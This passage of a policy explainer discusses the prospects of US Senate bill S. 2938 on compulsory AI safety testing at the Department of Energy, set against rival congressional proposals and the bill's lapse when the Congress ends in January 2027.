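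The idea of compulsory testing has fared much better than the bill. The bill's choice of the Department of Energy may be part of the reason. Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, said in September that she wanted AI safety handled at Commerce, "out in the open", rather than inside the national security apparatus. She was not discussing S. 2938, but its classified tests at a nuclear weapons agency are hard to reconcile with that aim. The bill also cannot stop a dangerous release. This made it easier for opponents of regulation to accept in 2025, but looks more like a weakness now.

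The administration's position had also shifted. A White House body called the SI Force gave developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing. Trump's statements in September are therefore a poor guide to his government's policy by December, although they may still indicate how he would treat a bill that limited his discretion.

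Blackburn's draft seems to be the only attempt so far to put the Energy Department program in a larger bill. None of the three Commerce proposals includes it.

### What happens on January 3

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills carry over from the first year of a Congress to the second but not into the next Congress, so S. 2938 will lapse that day unless both chambers pass it first. On December 5, they had 29 days left. The Senate can skip the committee stage if no senator objects, but the House would still have to pass the same text. The bill is very unlikely to become law in that time.

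Hawley and Blumenthal could reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, with or without changes. It would get a new number and a new committee referral, and its cosponsors would have to sign on again.

The committee may be friendlier by then, because Democrats take control of Congress in January. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on Commerce, called for "independent testing and real safeguards" in September and would be the natural choice to replace Cruz as chair. But she might prefer to start from her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, which she unveiled in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hawley would also lose his subcommittee chairmanship, but Democrats would have a good reason to keep him involved, because they would still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate legislation requires.
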